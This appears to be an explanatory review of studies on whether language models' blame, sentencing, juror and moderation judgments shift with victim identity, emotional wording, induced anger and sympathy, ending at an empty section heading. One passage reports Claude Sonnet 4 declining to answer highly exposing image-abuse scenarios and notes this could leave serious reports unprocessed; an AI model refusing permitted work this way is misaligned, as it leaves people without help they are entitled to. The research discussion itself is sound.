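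None of these scores measures blame. The models rated Lucia and Alicia, and Liu didn't ask how much Ariana or Michael was at fault. Other scenarios in the same study did ask for verdicts, sentences and damages, but they varied the prestige of a defendant or an expert witness. Liu found that a wrong makes the victim look better, whereas the question for vividness is the reverse, whether a victim who looks better makes the wrongdoer look worse. Asking the same models about Ariana could answer that question.

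### Victim labels in Chinese criminal cases

The effects of victim identity appear less dramatic in sentencing. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, JudiFair, from 1,100 Chinese judgments. They added one plain line to a case, such as "Victim is female" or "Victim has no savings", then swapped it for an alternative and left the rest unchanged. They did this for 65 labels covering victims, defendants, lawyers, judges and procedure, which produced 177,100 versions. They told 16 models to act as a judge in Chinese law and give a sentence in months, and ran 15 of them at the setting that minimises randomness.

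The outcome is therefore a remedy rather than blame. The researchers also left out cases where Chinese law makes a label relevant, so for the age label they dropped victims who were under 18 or elderly.

Victim age affected the sentence in only one model, GLM 4. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the excluded children and old people are the victims whose age would be most likely to arouse sympathy. Other labels had more influence. At least this many models gave significantly longer or shorter sentences:

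| Victim described as | Compared with | Longer sentence | Shorter sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an ethnic minority | Han Chinese | 8 models | None |
| A foreigner | Chinese | 5 models | 1 model |
| A Communist Party member | An ordinary citizen | 3 models | None |
| Female | Male | 2 models | 1 model |
| Without savings | Having a million yuan | 2 models | 6 models |
| Unemployed | A worker | 1 model | 3 models |
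| Registered in another province | Local | None | 4 models |
| Without a high school education | Educated to that level or above | None | 3 models |

Hu and colleagues counted a result as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. With 15 models, one or two should pass that test for any label even if no model were biased. The single significant result for age is therefore no more than chance would produce, and the mixed results for gender are not much stronger evidence of bias. The agreement of eight models about ethnic minority victims is very hard to explain by chance, and so is the result for savings.

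The effects were all smaller than 10%. In the models that were affected, sentences were about 2% to 8% longer when the victim was from a minority. A 5% increase adds three months to a five-year sentence, which matters to a prisoner but is far less than the average gap of more than five years between the models' sentences and the real ones.

Sympathy for the vulnerable doesn't explain the pattern very well. A victim with no savings is worse off than one with a million yuan, yet most of the models that reacted gave the offender a shorter sentence. Victims without work or much schooling also tended to bring shorter sentences, and party members longer ones. It looks more like the ranking of victims by respectability that worried Bandes and the majority in *Booth*. (In theft or fraud cases, a model might also infer that a richer victim lost more, although the stated facts were the same.)

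Gemini Flash 1.5 lengthened sentences by about 2% when the victim came from an ethnic minority and by about 12% when the presiding judge had no savings. Compassion doesn't explain the second increase, so some of these models may react to almost any prominent fact near the start of a case. The reported direction of effects also needs some caution. The main text describes the models as generally more lenient towards female defendants, but the appendix shows longer sentences for women in at least six models.

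The effect of a female victim was weak in the Chinese study but large in the Reddit posts, and the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which appears in both studies, roughly doubled its low rate of blame when a narrator's conduct affected a woman, but added about 5% to sentences when a crime victim was female. Most other models in the Chinese study didn't change their sentences when the victim was female.

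A criminal sentence depends heavily on the offence and the harm, which the case file describes at length, whereas a quarrel about moving house is more open to interpretation. The Reddit rewrites also repeated the person's gender in every pronoun, while JudiFair stated it in one line. Either difference could matter, and no one has tested the one-line label on questions of fault or the full rewrite on criminal sentencing.

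### Models that blame the victim

Attention to a victim can also count against her. *Reproduced by the Machine* (2026), by Peleg-Koriat and colleagues, examines whether models repeat myths about sexual offences in cases where someone shared a person's intimate images without consent. According to a summary by the medical education site Omnicuris, the researchers gave Grok 3, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten short scenarios that varied in the length of the relationship, the victim's role and how much of the body the images showed.

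All four models identified the perpetrator as mainly to blame, but some of their answers also implicitly criticized the victim. Grok 3's answers came closest to the myths, particularly in the more complex scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least likely to blame the victim.

These details concern the victim's history and behaviour more than her identity, and a fuller account of such a case would include them. Research on people has varied them too. For example, *Police Officer Perceptions of Non-consensual Dissemination of Intimate Images* (Zvi and Shechory-Bitton, 2020) varied whether the victim or her ex-boyfriend had taken the pictures. A report that explains how the images came to exist may be more moving, but it also gives a model details it could use to blame the victim.

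Asking who is mainly to blame can miss smaller shifts, because a model could move a fifth of the blame onto the victim and still name the right person. The study also used only ten scenarios to test three features, so it is better evidence that some models produce these myths than of which feature prompts them.

Claude Sonnet 4 often declined to answer when the images were highly exposing, much as it refused Liu's assault scenarios. If a platform used the model to screen complaints, these refusals could leave the most serious reports unprocessed, even though they can look like caution in a table of results. An audit that drops refusals would miss this problem.

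### Identity inside a vivid description

Only the vivid version of the cyclist case reveals that the cyclist is a woman. If a model blamed the driver more in that version, the reason might be the vivid details, such as the shopping on the road and the boys' names, or it might be the victim's gender. With GPT-5 mini, a change of gender shifted verdicts by several percentage points without any vivid detail. A fairer plain version would therefore begin with "a woman on a bicycle".

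Gender is the easiest of these signals to spot, but a name can also suggest ethnicity, and shopping on the handlebars may suggest how much money the cyclist has. Details chosen to make Doyle seem real also place her in social groups, and the Chinese results suggest that membership in some groups would make the verdict more favorable to the driver. A description of a cyclist who had just lost her job could add sympathy but also lower her status, and the two effects could partly cancel out.

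The identity audits didn't measure how much blame a vivid description would add when the victim is the same kind of person in both versions. None of them gave the victim a family, a voice or a scene, and a model that reacts strongly to "she" might not react to any of these. The Reddit study found that models blame a narrator more for the same conduct towards a woman than towards a man. But it had no version in which the other person's gender was unknown, so it doesn't show whether "Helen Doyle" would raise the driver's blame compared with "a cyclist", or whether "Henry Doyle" would lower it.

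## Emotional wording in the text a model judges

If both versions of the cyclist case describe a woman, her gender can't explain a difference in blame. The main remaining explanation is the wording, such as the scattered shopping and the cries for the boys. Several experiments have tested whether emotional language changes a model's answers, but the emotion usually belongs to someone other than a victim, such as the person who acted, the user asking the question, or the model itself after researchers have made it "angry".

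### Emotion in the person who acted

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a short emotional phrase to descriptions of everyday acts. Seven models rated how acceptable each act was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In one description, the narrator bought a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter, "feeling joy" in the positive version and "feeling remorse" in the negative version. GPT-5.1 chose the emotions from a list of twelve and inserted them using one of four templates. Saim and Jiang did not allow it to explain why the narrator felt that way, because an explanation could have added facts.

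The main test used 4,678 situations from r/AmItheAsshole that involved contested norms. A second test used 1,008 claims about what somebody deserves, in groups of four. In one group, the narrator expects a boyfriend to pay only for a dinner out, and each claim gives a different reason. Two of the reasons are sensible (an anniversary and a birthday) and two are not (his brother has died, or the narrator cheated on him). The researchers added the same emotion to all four claims in a group and checked whether it reversed a model's ranking of the sensible and unreasonable pairs.

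| Model | Rating change, positive emotion | Rating change, negative emotion | Order reversed, positive emotion | Order reversed, negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
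| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |

(The rating changes come from the contested situations and the reversals from the claims about desert.)

The smallest models' ratings changed most, while those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed little on average. But a small average can hide larger changes in opposite directions. GPT-5.1's rating changes had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so a fair number of its individual ratings must have moved by a point or more. Saim and Jiang describe reversals as cases where the unreasonable claims ranked higher, but their formula counts any change of order, including one that corrects a mistaken ranking.

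Some of these shifts are defensible. Remorse raised acceptability in most models even though it is a negative emotion, and relief often lowered it. A narrator who feels remorse has at least noticed that something was wrong, whereas relief may suggest that the narrator expected trouble. One of the templates began "Out of [emotion]", which gives the narrator a motive, and in the path model of Malle and colleagues a person's reasons are proper grounds for blame. The shifts in ratings of claims about what someone deserves are harder to defend. Qwen3 30B rated reasonable claims roughly 2 points lower when the narrator was angry, even though anger has no bearing on whether an anniversary is a good reason for dinner.

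Clear norms did not reliably reduce the shifts in ratings. When Saim and Jiang repeated the test on acts that people broadly agree about, ratings shifted by similar amounts. With a positive emotion, Llama 3.1 8B's ratings rose by 1.18 points for these acts, compared with 0.92 for the contested acts.

Four people also rated 100 of the situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original texts, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one, and only one of the four followed the pattern that most models showed. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' systematic shifts, but four raters are too few to establish that, and their averages moved about as much as GPT-5.1's did. The raters also varied a great deal, and one rated acts 0.85 points higher when the narrator felt a negative emotion. Saim and Jiang cite an earlier study of Reddit dilemmas by Sachdeva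 and van Nuenen, which instead found that models overlooked emotional cues that human raters relied on.

The rating prompt is a more serious problem. A model saw all three versions together, with an instruction to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added". It could easily take this as a hint that the emotion ought to matter. A model judging a real complaint would see only one version and get no such hint, so the shifts might well be smaller.

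The emotion also belonged to the narrator, who was the person being judged. The equivalent in the cyclist case would be a driver who turned right "feeling anger". That anger might be evidence of how carefully the driver looked, but Doyle's distress after the collision is not. The experiment therefore shows that a few emotional words can change a model's moral ratings, but not that describing a victim's emotion makes a model judge the accused more harshly.

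### Making the judge angry

Vivid wording might also increase blame by putting the judge in something like an angry state, which then affects how it interprets the driver's conduct. Researchers can test whether such a state has this effect by inducing it directly.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave models short cases of negligence or wrongdoing. In one, a used-car salesman knowingly sells a car with a hidden defect, and the customer later pays $1,000 to repair it. The models rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the person should be blamed and, separately, that the punishment should be severe. Earlier research had found that anger from an unrelated source makes people judge such cases more harshly.

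The researchers induced anger in two ways. The first was a prompt telling the model to pretend to be a person feeling angry, with examples of what such a person might say. The second altered the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of the network. The researchers used a dataset of emotional and neutral texts to find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to anger. They then pushed the activations in that direction while the model wrote its answer:

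> new activation = h + β × v / ‖v‖

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the anger direction, ‖*v*‖ is its length, and *β* sets the strength of the push. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, they applied the push at layers 25 and 26. The prompt didn't mention anger.

The two methods produced different written reasoning. After the angry prompt, the model typically wrote that the user wanted it to act angry, then tried to work out what an angry person would choose. With altered activations, the reasoning became agitated and didn't refer to any instruction. Tak and colleagues call the first "thinking about emotion" and the second "emotional thinking". The second is the better analogy for a moving description of Doyle, because nobody instructs the model to be moved by it.

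When models reasoned before answering, altering their activations tended to raise both blame and recommended punishment, as anger does in people. Without reasoning, the same change could have a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect, depending on the model. The Olmo 3 models responded weakly or inconsistently to the angry prompt but shifted quite strongly when the researchers altered their activations. Tak and colleagues discuss the direction of these shifts rather than how many verdicts they would change. The models answered on a scale, so they didn't have to decide whether anyone was liable.

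The reasoning result counts against the idea that a model will be fairer if it thinks first. In the same study, reasoning made models' choices between gambles much more consistent but also more responsive to induced emotion. In a further test with the smaller Qwen3, altering the activations only while the model wrote its reasoning shifted its choices about money by roughly as much as altering them throughout. Much of the emotion's effect therefore seems to come through the reasoning, although nobody repeated that test on the blame cases. Raiyan similarly found that general reasoning widened the gap in donations.

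Tak and colleagues suspect that the "anger" direction mixes anger with moral outrage or something close to compassion. Angry people usually recommend less welfare support for people in hardship, but inducing anger in many of the models increased the support they recommended. Disgust had a more expected effect. It made models condemn acts more strongly overall, though they still condemned the more harmful acts most. This is compatible with the conclusion of van Doorn and colleagues that disgust explains why gruesome evidence affects human jurors.

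The researchers supplied the anger themselves and deliberately used neutral cases, so the experiment does not show whether vivid descriptions would have the same effect. To make that connection, someone would first have to show that reading details such as the boys' names and the shopping on the road pushes a model's activations towards anger.

### Asking a model how it feels

Just asking a model about its emotions can make it harsher. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), models played a game about unfairness. One player divides 30 points with a second player, who has to accept. The model is a third player, who has 10 points and can give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. The splits ranged from 15–15 to 20–10. Four models played 60 rounds each in the role of 1,017 real participants, whose age, gender and psychological test scores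 were in the prompt.

In the main version, the model first rated how pleasant and how intense its emotion was, each from −100 to 100. The models punished far more often than people did, with odds about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1 and about 12 times as high for o3-mini. People punished more as the split became more unfair, while the models' punishment jumped once the split reached 16–14 and stayed high. The price of punishing also reduced the models' punishment less than it reduced people's.

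The researchers then removed the questions about emotion and compared the results. In their regression, asking about emotions roughly doubled the odds that a person would punish. The effect was about the same in o3-mini, but the odds rose more than fivefold in DeepSeek-R1 and about elevenfold in DeepSeek-V3.

Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that models use emotion-like states to make decisions. A plainer explanation is that a model that has just written "−80" has that number in its context when it decides, and punishing is more consistent with it than letting the matter go. Being asked the question may also suggest that the split deserves a reaction. Liu and colleagues tried to rule out the effect of answering any extra question by giving some participants arithmetic instead. People did punish slightly more after the emotion questions (d = 0.19), but Liu and colleagues don't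 report this comparison for models.

The outcome in this game is a remedy rather than blame, and the victim is called "Player 2", with no name or story. If a platform's prompt asks a model to rate how distressing a report is before choosing a sanction, the rating could make the sanction harsher, and a vivid report would probably get a higher rating.

### Emotion from the user

The smallest effects come from tests with definite right answers. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing the user's emotion before questions from six standard benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday social situations. Across three models, the emotional sentence usually changed accuracy very little. Changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made only a modest difference on the medical questions, and sentences written by graduate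 students gave much the same result as those written by GPT-4o.

The effects varied more on the social questions, which are the closest of the six to judging a person's conduct. Individual answers can also change while accuracy stays stable. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose the most helpful emotion for each question. Choosing this way improved accuracy more reliably than using one emotion throughout, which could happen only if the emotional sentence changed some answers.

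Whether one glance in the mirror was careless has no answer key, so emotional wording may well matter more there than in arithmetic.

### Graders and moderators

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models that compare or score answers for twelve possible biases, including sensitivity to emotional wording. For most of the biases, a model edited the instructions or one of two answers, and the researchers checked whether the judge still preferred the same answer. The sentiment test used 500 mathematics and science questions. One example adds "Regrettably" and a lament about the cruelty of reality to the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. A sound judge should ignore the added wording and grade the arithmetic. Ye and colleagues tested six models, which are now old, and concluded that the better ones did well overall but still had significant biases in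 certain tasks.

Two later papers use the same idea. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) covers politeness as well as emotional tone, and warns that a judge might mistake either for quality. *BiasScope* (2026) adds that a judge with this bias may undervalue a more accurate answer written in a neutral tone. In all three papers, the emotional language is in the answer being judged, so whoever wrote it is closer to the accused than to a victim.

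In psychology, "compassion fade" means that people feel less compassion as the number of victims grows. Ye and colleagues use the term for one of the twelve biases in their benchmark. A judge shows this bias when it treats an answer differently because the answer carries the name of a well-known model, such as GPT-4, instead of an anonymous label. *BiasScope* uses the same definition. A good score on this bias therefore provides no evidence about how a model responds to suffering.

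The benchmark's "distraction" test is more relevant. It adds an irrelevant personal detail about the writer of one answer, such as a love of pasta with homemade tomato sauce. This is close to vividness, but the detail is cheerful, concerns the person being assessed and has nothing to do with harm.

The sentiment tests don't measure how a judge responds to an appeal for sympathy, because the emotional wording in them is part of the answer and doesn't ask for anything. Suppose a student adds a note to an essay saying that her father died that week and she needs to pass. The note shouldn't change the mark for the essay's quality, although it might be a good reason for an extension. To measure the note's effect, a researcher would need to submit the same essay with and without it, and ask separately for a mark and for a decision about the deadline.

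Abuse reports written in emotional language combine features that these experiments tested separately. The reporter is the user, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues, and the emotion is part of the case, as in the study by Saim and Jiang. But the reporter is also the alleged victim and wants the platform to punish somebody else. Neither study included that combination, so their results don't show how often a frightened complaint would get an innocent post removed.

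A direct test could attach two complaints to the same post. Both would state which rule the post broke, but the second would add that the reporter is shaking and can't sleep. If the platform bans threats, the model should use the post to decide whether it contains a threat, even where the lost sleep may justifiably affect the penalty.

### Active and passive voice

A writer can also change how prominent the accused is without using emotional words. "A driver hit a cyclist" mentions the driver, while "a cyclist was hit" does not. Research on people has found that leaving out the person who acted can make that person seem less responsible.

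In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tried a similar change on four models. The models predicted whether a passer-by who witnesses a car break-in would go to the police, ask a neighbour for help or leave. Changing "someone broke into a car" to "a car was broken into" lowered GPT-3.5's predictions of going to the police by 13.2 percentage points.

For the four models combined, the same change made almost no difference. They predicted going to the police 76.8% of the time with the active wording and 75.8% with the passive wording that left out the culprit. If each model gave the same number of answers, the rates for the other three must have moved about 3 points in the opposite direction on average.

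Basu and Chakraborty put more weight on a different comparison. A passive sentence that named the agent gave 80.6%, 4.8 points more than the passive sentence without an agent, and they suggest that mentioning the agent makes the crime seem more serious. But the active sentence also names the agent, and its result was much closer to that of the passive sentence without one. The pattern could just as easily come from differences between particular phrasings.

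The models in this test predicted what a witness would do, which is quite different from blaming the burglar. The result is still a useful warning for anyone who writes matched pairs. If the plain version reads "a cyclist was hit" and the vivid version reads "a driver hit Helen Doyle", the vivid version also makes the driver more prominent, and a similarly small change has considerably shifted at least one model's answers.

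## Sympathy against rules in simulated court cases

Most of the shifts described so far appeared when a model had no firm rule to apply, as with a Reddit quarrel or a hypothetical donation. In a court case, a legal rule may settle the outcome regardless of how a reader feels about the people involved. Experiments with simulated cases suggest that some models follow such rules more closely than experienced judges do. But the clearest results come from legal questions that have little to do with how careful anyone was.

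### The war-crimes appeal

The best-known experiment began with human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly modified version of a real war-crimes appeal from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The briefs were fictitious and focused on one simple point of law. The judges could affirm or overturn the lower court's decision.

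The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, based on legally irrelevant characteristics, and whether a precedent (an earlier court decision) supported the lower court's decision or went against it. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions of the case. The effect of sympathy is the difference in decisions between all judges who read about the sympathetic defendant and all who read about the unsympathetic one, regardless of precedent. The effect of precedent is calculated by grouping the same decisions by precedent, regardless of defendant.

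The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. Affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 percentage points. With 31 judges, or about 15 for each defendant, that gap amounts to roughly seven decisions, so its true size is very uncertain. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics, so a reader of those reasons alone would have concluded that sympathy played no part.

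In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2023) reported the opposite result when 91 students from elite US law schools decided the same case. The students' decisions followed the precedent rather than the defendant's character.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it behaved like the students.

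| Who decided | Effect of sympathy for the defendant | Effect of precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | Strong: a 45-point gap in affirmance rates | None detected |
| 91 law students | None detected | Strong |
| GPT-4o | None detected | Strong |

According to *Study* (Mousicos, 2025), a news report on the experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students did so in 85%. These rates alone can't rule out an effect of sympathy. If a model departs from precedent in 10% of cases, always in favour of the sympathetic defendant, its decisions for the two defendants differ by 20 percentage points. Comparing the two defendants directly gives better evidence. Mousicos also reports that a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges 65% of the time, but no judge saw both defendants, so the experiment can't show how many judges changed their minds.

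These results don't establish whether GPT-4o applied the law well. Spamann and Klöhn call the precedent "weak", and a good judge may have sound reasons to give it little weight, so a strong response to it could mean that GPT-4o defers too much to precedent. The experiment also used a single case, and having GPT-4o answer it many times doesn't show how the model handles appeals in general.

### Prompting GPT-4o to act like a judge

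Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like the human judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. According to Mousicos, they introduced it to legal realism, the theory that judges' decisions depend partly on things outside the law, and urged it to think about justice more broadly.

Prompting GPT-4o to be sympathetic did not work. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, report that even when the model mentioned the sympathetic facts, it treated them as legally irrelevant. A model that resists an instruction to be sympathetic would probably also resist a moving paragraph in a brief.

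The same article, which Anthropic's Claude drafted from the paper and Posner and Saran lightly edited, goes further and calls the tendency "deeply embedded" in GPT-4o's architecture. A handful of failed prompts can't establish that, since instructions can also fail because of how a company trained the model, how the case file presents the issue, or how the instructions are worded.

Posner suggested a more specific explanation in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he argued that models learn the "official story" of law from the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, without access to the motives behind the decisions. This fits what Spamann and Klöhn found. If judges respond to a defendant's character but leave it out of their opinions, a model trained on those opinions will learn that character doesn't matter.

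If Posner is right, a model's resistance to sympathy may depend on it treating the text as a legal problem. People who discuss quarrels on Reddit have no reason to hide their sympathies, so a model could learn to ignore sympathy in an appeal and still respond to it in an abuse report. Nobody has tested this by giving a model the same dispute once as a lawsuit and once as a complaint to a platform.

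### A car accident and GPT-5

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), is closer to the cyclist case because it involves a road injury. A driver gives a friend a lift and has an accident that injures the friend. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that the experiment varied the legal test, the location of the accident and how sympathetic the parties were, and compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges.

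However, the judge had to decide which state's law applied, not whether the driver was careless. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and the case was before a court in a third state. Some courts use a rule, such as applying the law of the place where the accident happened. Others use a standard, such as asking which state has the closest connection with the dispute. A standard gives the judge more discretion, so one might expect sympathy to have more influence.

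GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, under both the rule and the standard, although some other models made errors. The human judges were less consistent. Posner and Saran count a departure from their reading of the law as an error, but they accept that a judge who departs from a standard may just be using the discretion it allows.

GPT-5's legal work here is impressive, but it is weak evidence that models resist sympathy better than people do. The human results come from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), which found no evidence that sympathy affected the 61 judges either. The judges made mistakes, but sympathy doesn't seem to have caused them.

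A perfect score can also hide a small bias, much as the clear-cut Reddit posts did, because only questions that are difficult for the model could reveal it. GPT-5's training data may have included the published experiment and which details the researchers considered irrelevant.

### Whether departing from the rule is a strength

Posner and Saran infer that GPT-4o judges worse than professional judges, because it decided much as law students do and few people think students judge better than professionals. They also argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because people can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad moral, social or practical result.

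The inference from students is weaker than it looks, because experienced judges can be better overall without being better in every way they differ from students. They know more procedure and have seen more witnesses, but they could also have picked up bad habits, possibly including responding to a defendant's personality.

A judge who departs from precedent to avoid an injustice should be able to explain what the injustice is. The judges in the war-crimes experiment didn't mention in their written reasons the characteristics that seem to have influenced them, so they may not have been exercising the kind of wisdom Posner and Saran have in mind. They may not have noticed the influence, or they may have noticed it and known it wasn't a legal ground for a decision.

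Some judges also reject the idea of departing from the law to avoid a bad result. In a 2025 magazine column on the experiment, written with Rapoport, the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says she must follow the law even when that means setting a bad precedent: "I will hold my nose and do it". She can still criticise the rule in a footnote, urge a higher court to reconsider it, or warn the lawyers in advance that they should settle. She also mentions some limited power to "do equity", meaning to reach a fair result where the law leaves room. This lets her be flexible without deciding a case by how likeable somebody is.

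A related defence of models is that they are more consistent than judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared criminal sentences and found that every model tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. Consistency helps defendants, whose sentences should not depend on which judge they get. But a model can come close to the average by always choosing a middling sentence. If most judges are harsher when the victim is appealing, their average will include that bias, and a model that matches the average will reproduce it.

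Even if Posner and Saran are right about mercy, their argument applies poorly to vividly described victims. Mercy reduces a punishment the law allows, whereas a judge who calls the driver careless because Helen Doyle's story is moving blames the driver for something they did not do. Legal systems have long allowed leniency through pardons and discretion in sentencing, but they have no similar tradition of finding people at fault out of sympathy for the person they hurt.

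### Emotional statements by defendants

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, by Cho-Ying Wu of Bosch, uses a benchmark called JuryBench to test models on trials that depend on disputed facts and the accused's intent rather than on precedent. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 contested criminal cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them and sent 67 back for rewriting. Each case has two alternative defendants, one who fits a social stereotype and one who defies it, and each defendant appears with and without a statement to the jury.

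In one case, a woman kills her partner with a single stab wound during a late-night argument in her apartment. He had sent her threatening messages. In her statement, she describes herself as a terrified mother who never planned to hurt anyone, says he came at her with a bottle, and apologises.

Twenty models each played 12 jurors. The juror profiles give details such as age, job and political experience, along with an ideology score from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). One juror is a 28-year-old law firm assistant in Chicago who attended Black Lives Matter protests and scores +3. Each juror chose a verdict from a list that included "not guilty" and several possible crimes. (Wu counts 432,000 decisions in total, though 500 cases, 20 models, 12 jurors and four versions would make 480,000.)

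To compare verdicts, a legal expert gave every charge a severity score from 0 to 15. Zero means not guilty or fully justified, for example by self-defence. Scores up to 5 cover lesser crimes, which usually carry no more than a year in custody, and higher scores cover felonies. A score of 15 is for the most serious crimes, such as those punishable by life in prison or death. The scale takes account of intention, so a reckless killing scores differently from a deliberate one. This makes the score a closer measure of blame than a sentence in months, but it combines whether the defendant is guilty with which crime they are guilty of.

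Depending on the model, the statement left the severity of 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged. Average severity rose in 15 of the 20 models. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Lighter verdict after the statement | Heavier verdict | Same severity | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 5% | 80% | −0.55 |
| Grok-4.3 | 19% | 12% | 69% | −0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 7% | 86% | +0.05 |
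| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 82% | +0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 14% | 78% | +0.39 |
| Qwen3 | 11% | 19% | 70% | +0.59 |

The average changes are small on a 15-point scale, partly because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Kimi K2.5 changed the severity of nearly a third of its verdicts, but about half of those changes were toward harsher verdicts and half toward more lenient ones, and its average severity rose by only 0.14. The difference between acquittal and a manslaughter conviction matters a great deal to a defendant, even if an opposite change in another case cancels it out in the average. Some of the verdict changes are probably random, but Wu doesn't report how many.

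The jurors' explanations suggest why a plea for sympathy can backfire. Some jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. Others found the statement inconsistent or theatrical. One of these, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 juror, would have acquitted without the statement but voted to convict after hearing it. Statements that helped often included a defence as well as an emotional appeal. For example, a Gemini 3 Flash juror acquitted a woman of concealing a crime after she explained that she was protecting her family from retaliation.

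Wu tried to separate these influences. The lawyer rated each statement from 1 to 5 for emotional power and for remorse, and Wu calculated a "background fit" for each pairing of juror and defendant:

> background fit = juror's ideology score × defendant's affinity score

The affinity score runs from −5 to +5 and estimates whether conservative or liberal jurors would feel closer to the defendant. A juror at −4 has a fit of +12 with a defendant at −3 and a fit of −12 with a defendant at +3. A regression then estimated how strongly each of the three factors was associated with lighter verdicts after the statement.

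Background fit had the most consistent effect. It was associated with lighter verdicts in most models and never significantly with heavier ones. Stronger emotion was associated with lighter verdicts in a small majority of models, but with heavier ones in some, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Remorse made no clear difference in half of the models.

Background fit was prominent partly because of the instructions. Wu told the models that their role's background might affect their decision, so a model that favoured a defendant similar to its character was playing its assigned role. Wu also told jurors to "especially consider" the defendant's speech, but left that instruction out when there was no speech. A platform's moderation model would normally have neither instruction.

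Twelve people without legal training judged 25 of the cases, first without the statement and then with it. The severity of their verdicts stayed the same 70% of the time and rose by 0.29 points on average, much like the models' results. Their most common reason for a heavier verdict was that remorse suggested guilt. But they may have been reluctant to change their first answers, and 12 people are too few to represent a jury pool.

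### What a rule can protect

In JuryBench, a moving statement changed the severity of 14% to 32% of verdicts, even though the jurors had a list of charges and an instruction to acquit unless the evidence proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Part of that change was proper, because the statement claimed self-defence, which bears on guilt. The benchmark doesn't include a version with the same defence in plain language, so it can't show how much the emotion added.

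None of these studies varied how vividly a case described the victim while keeping everything else the same. *Silicon Formalism* comes closest because one party in its case is an injured passenger, but the legal question was which state's law applied. No published trial simulation with language models appears to have varied a victim impact statement or photographs of an injury, which are the standard materials in experiments with human mock jurors.

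Researchers led by the psychologist Pekka Santtila had GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet act as jurors in sexual assault cases. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that the models were more consistent than human jurors and had a higher threshold for finding a defendant guilty. They also shared some human biases, and the paper itself, *LLMs AS SIMULATED JURORS*, singles out harsher judgments of White defendants and of those facing multiple accusations. A second accusation can be real evidence, so harsher judgments in those cases are not always biased. The high threshold might also protect defendants from a vivid complaint, but the study measured the effect of the facts of a case rather than how movingly they were described.

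A rule should help more when it leaves less to judgment. Suppose the law required a driver who crosses a cycle lane to look in the mirror twice. In both versions of the cyclist case, the driver looked once and so broke the rule, and a model that applies rules as faithfully as GPT-5 did should reach the same verdict in both. The actual test of careful driving is a matter of degree. To apply it, the model has to decide how bad a single glance was, and the description of Doyle could influence that decision, much as disgust seems to have influenced how jurors in the guardrail lawsuit read unrelated evidence.

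The appeal in *Judge AI* left little room for sympathy to influence the decision, because the briefs focused on a point of law. The Chinese sentencing audit gave the models more discretion, since they had to choose a number of months, and even one-line facts about the victim changed the length of some sentences.

The same distinction applies to platforms. A ban on publishing somebody's home address works almost like a rule, because a post either contains the address or doesn't. A ban on "abusive" behaviour requires a judgment of degree, so a person who sounds frightened or writes eloquently when reporting it can more easily sway the decision.

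## How to measure the effect of vivid description on blame

An audit could measure the effect by giving a language model several versions of the same case that differ only in how vividly they describe the victim, then comparing the verdicts. Researchers have already used most of the methods this requires to look for bias against patients, job applicants and people in Reddit disputes. Their results show that comparing two matched versions can easily be misleading.

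### Five versions of one case

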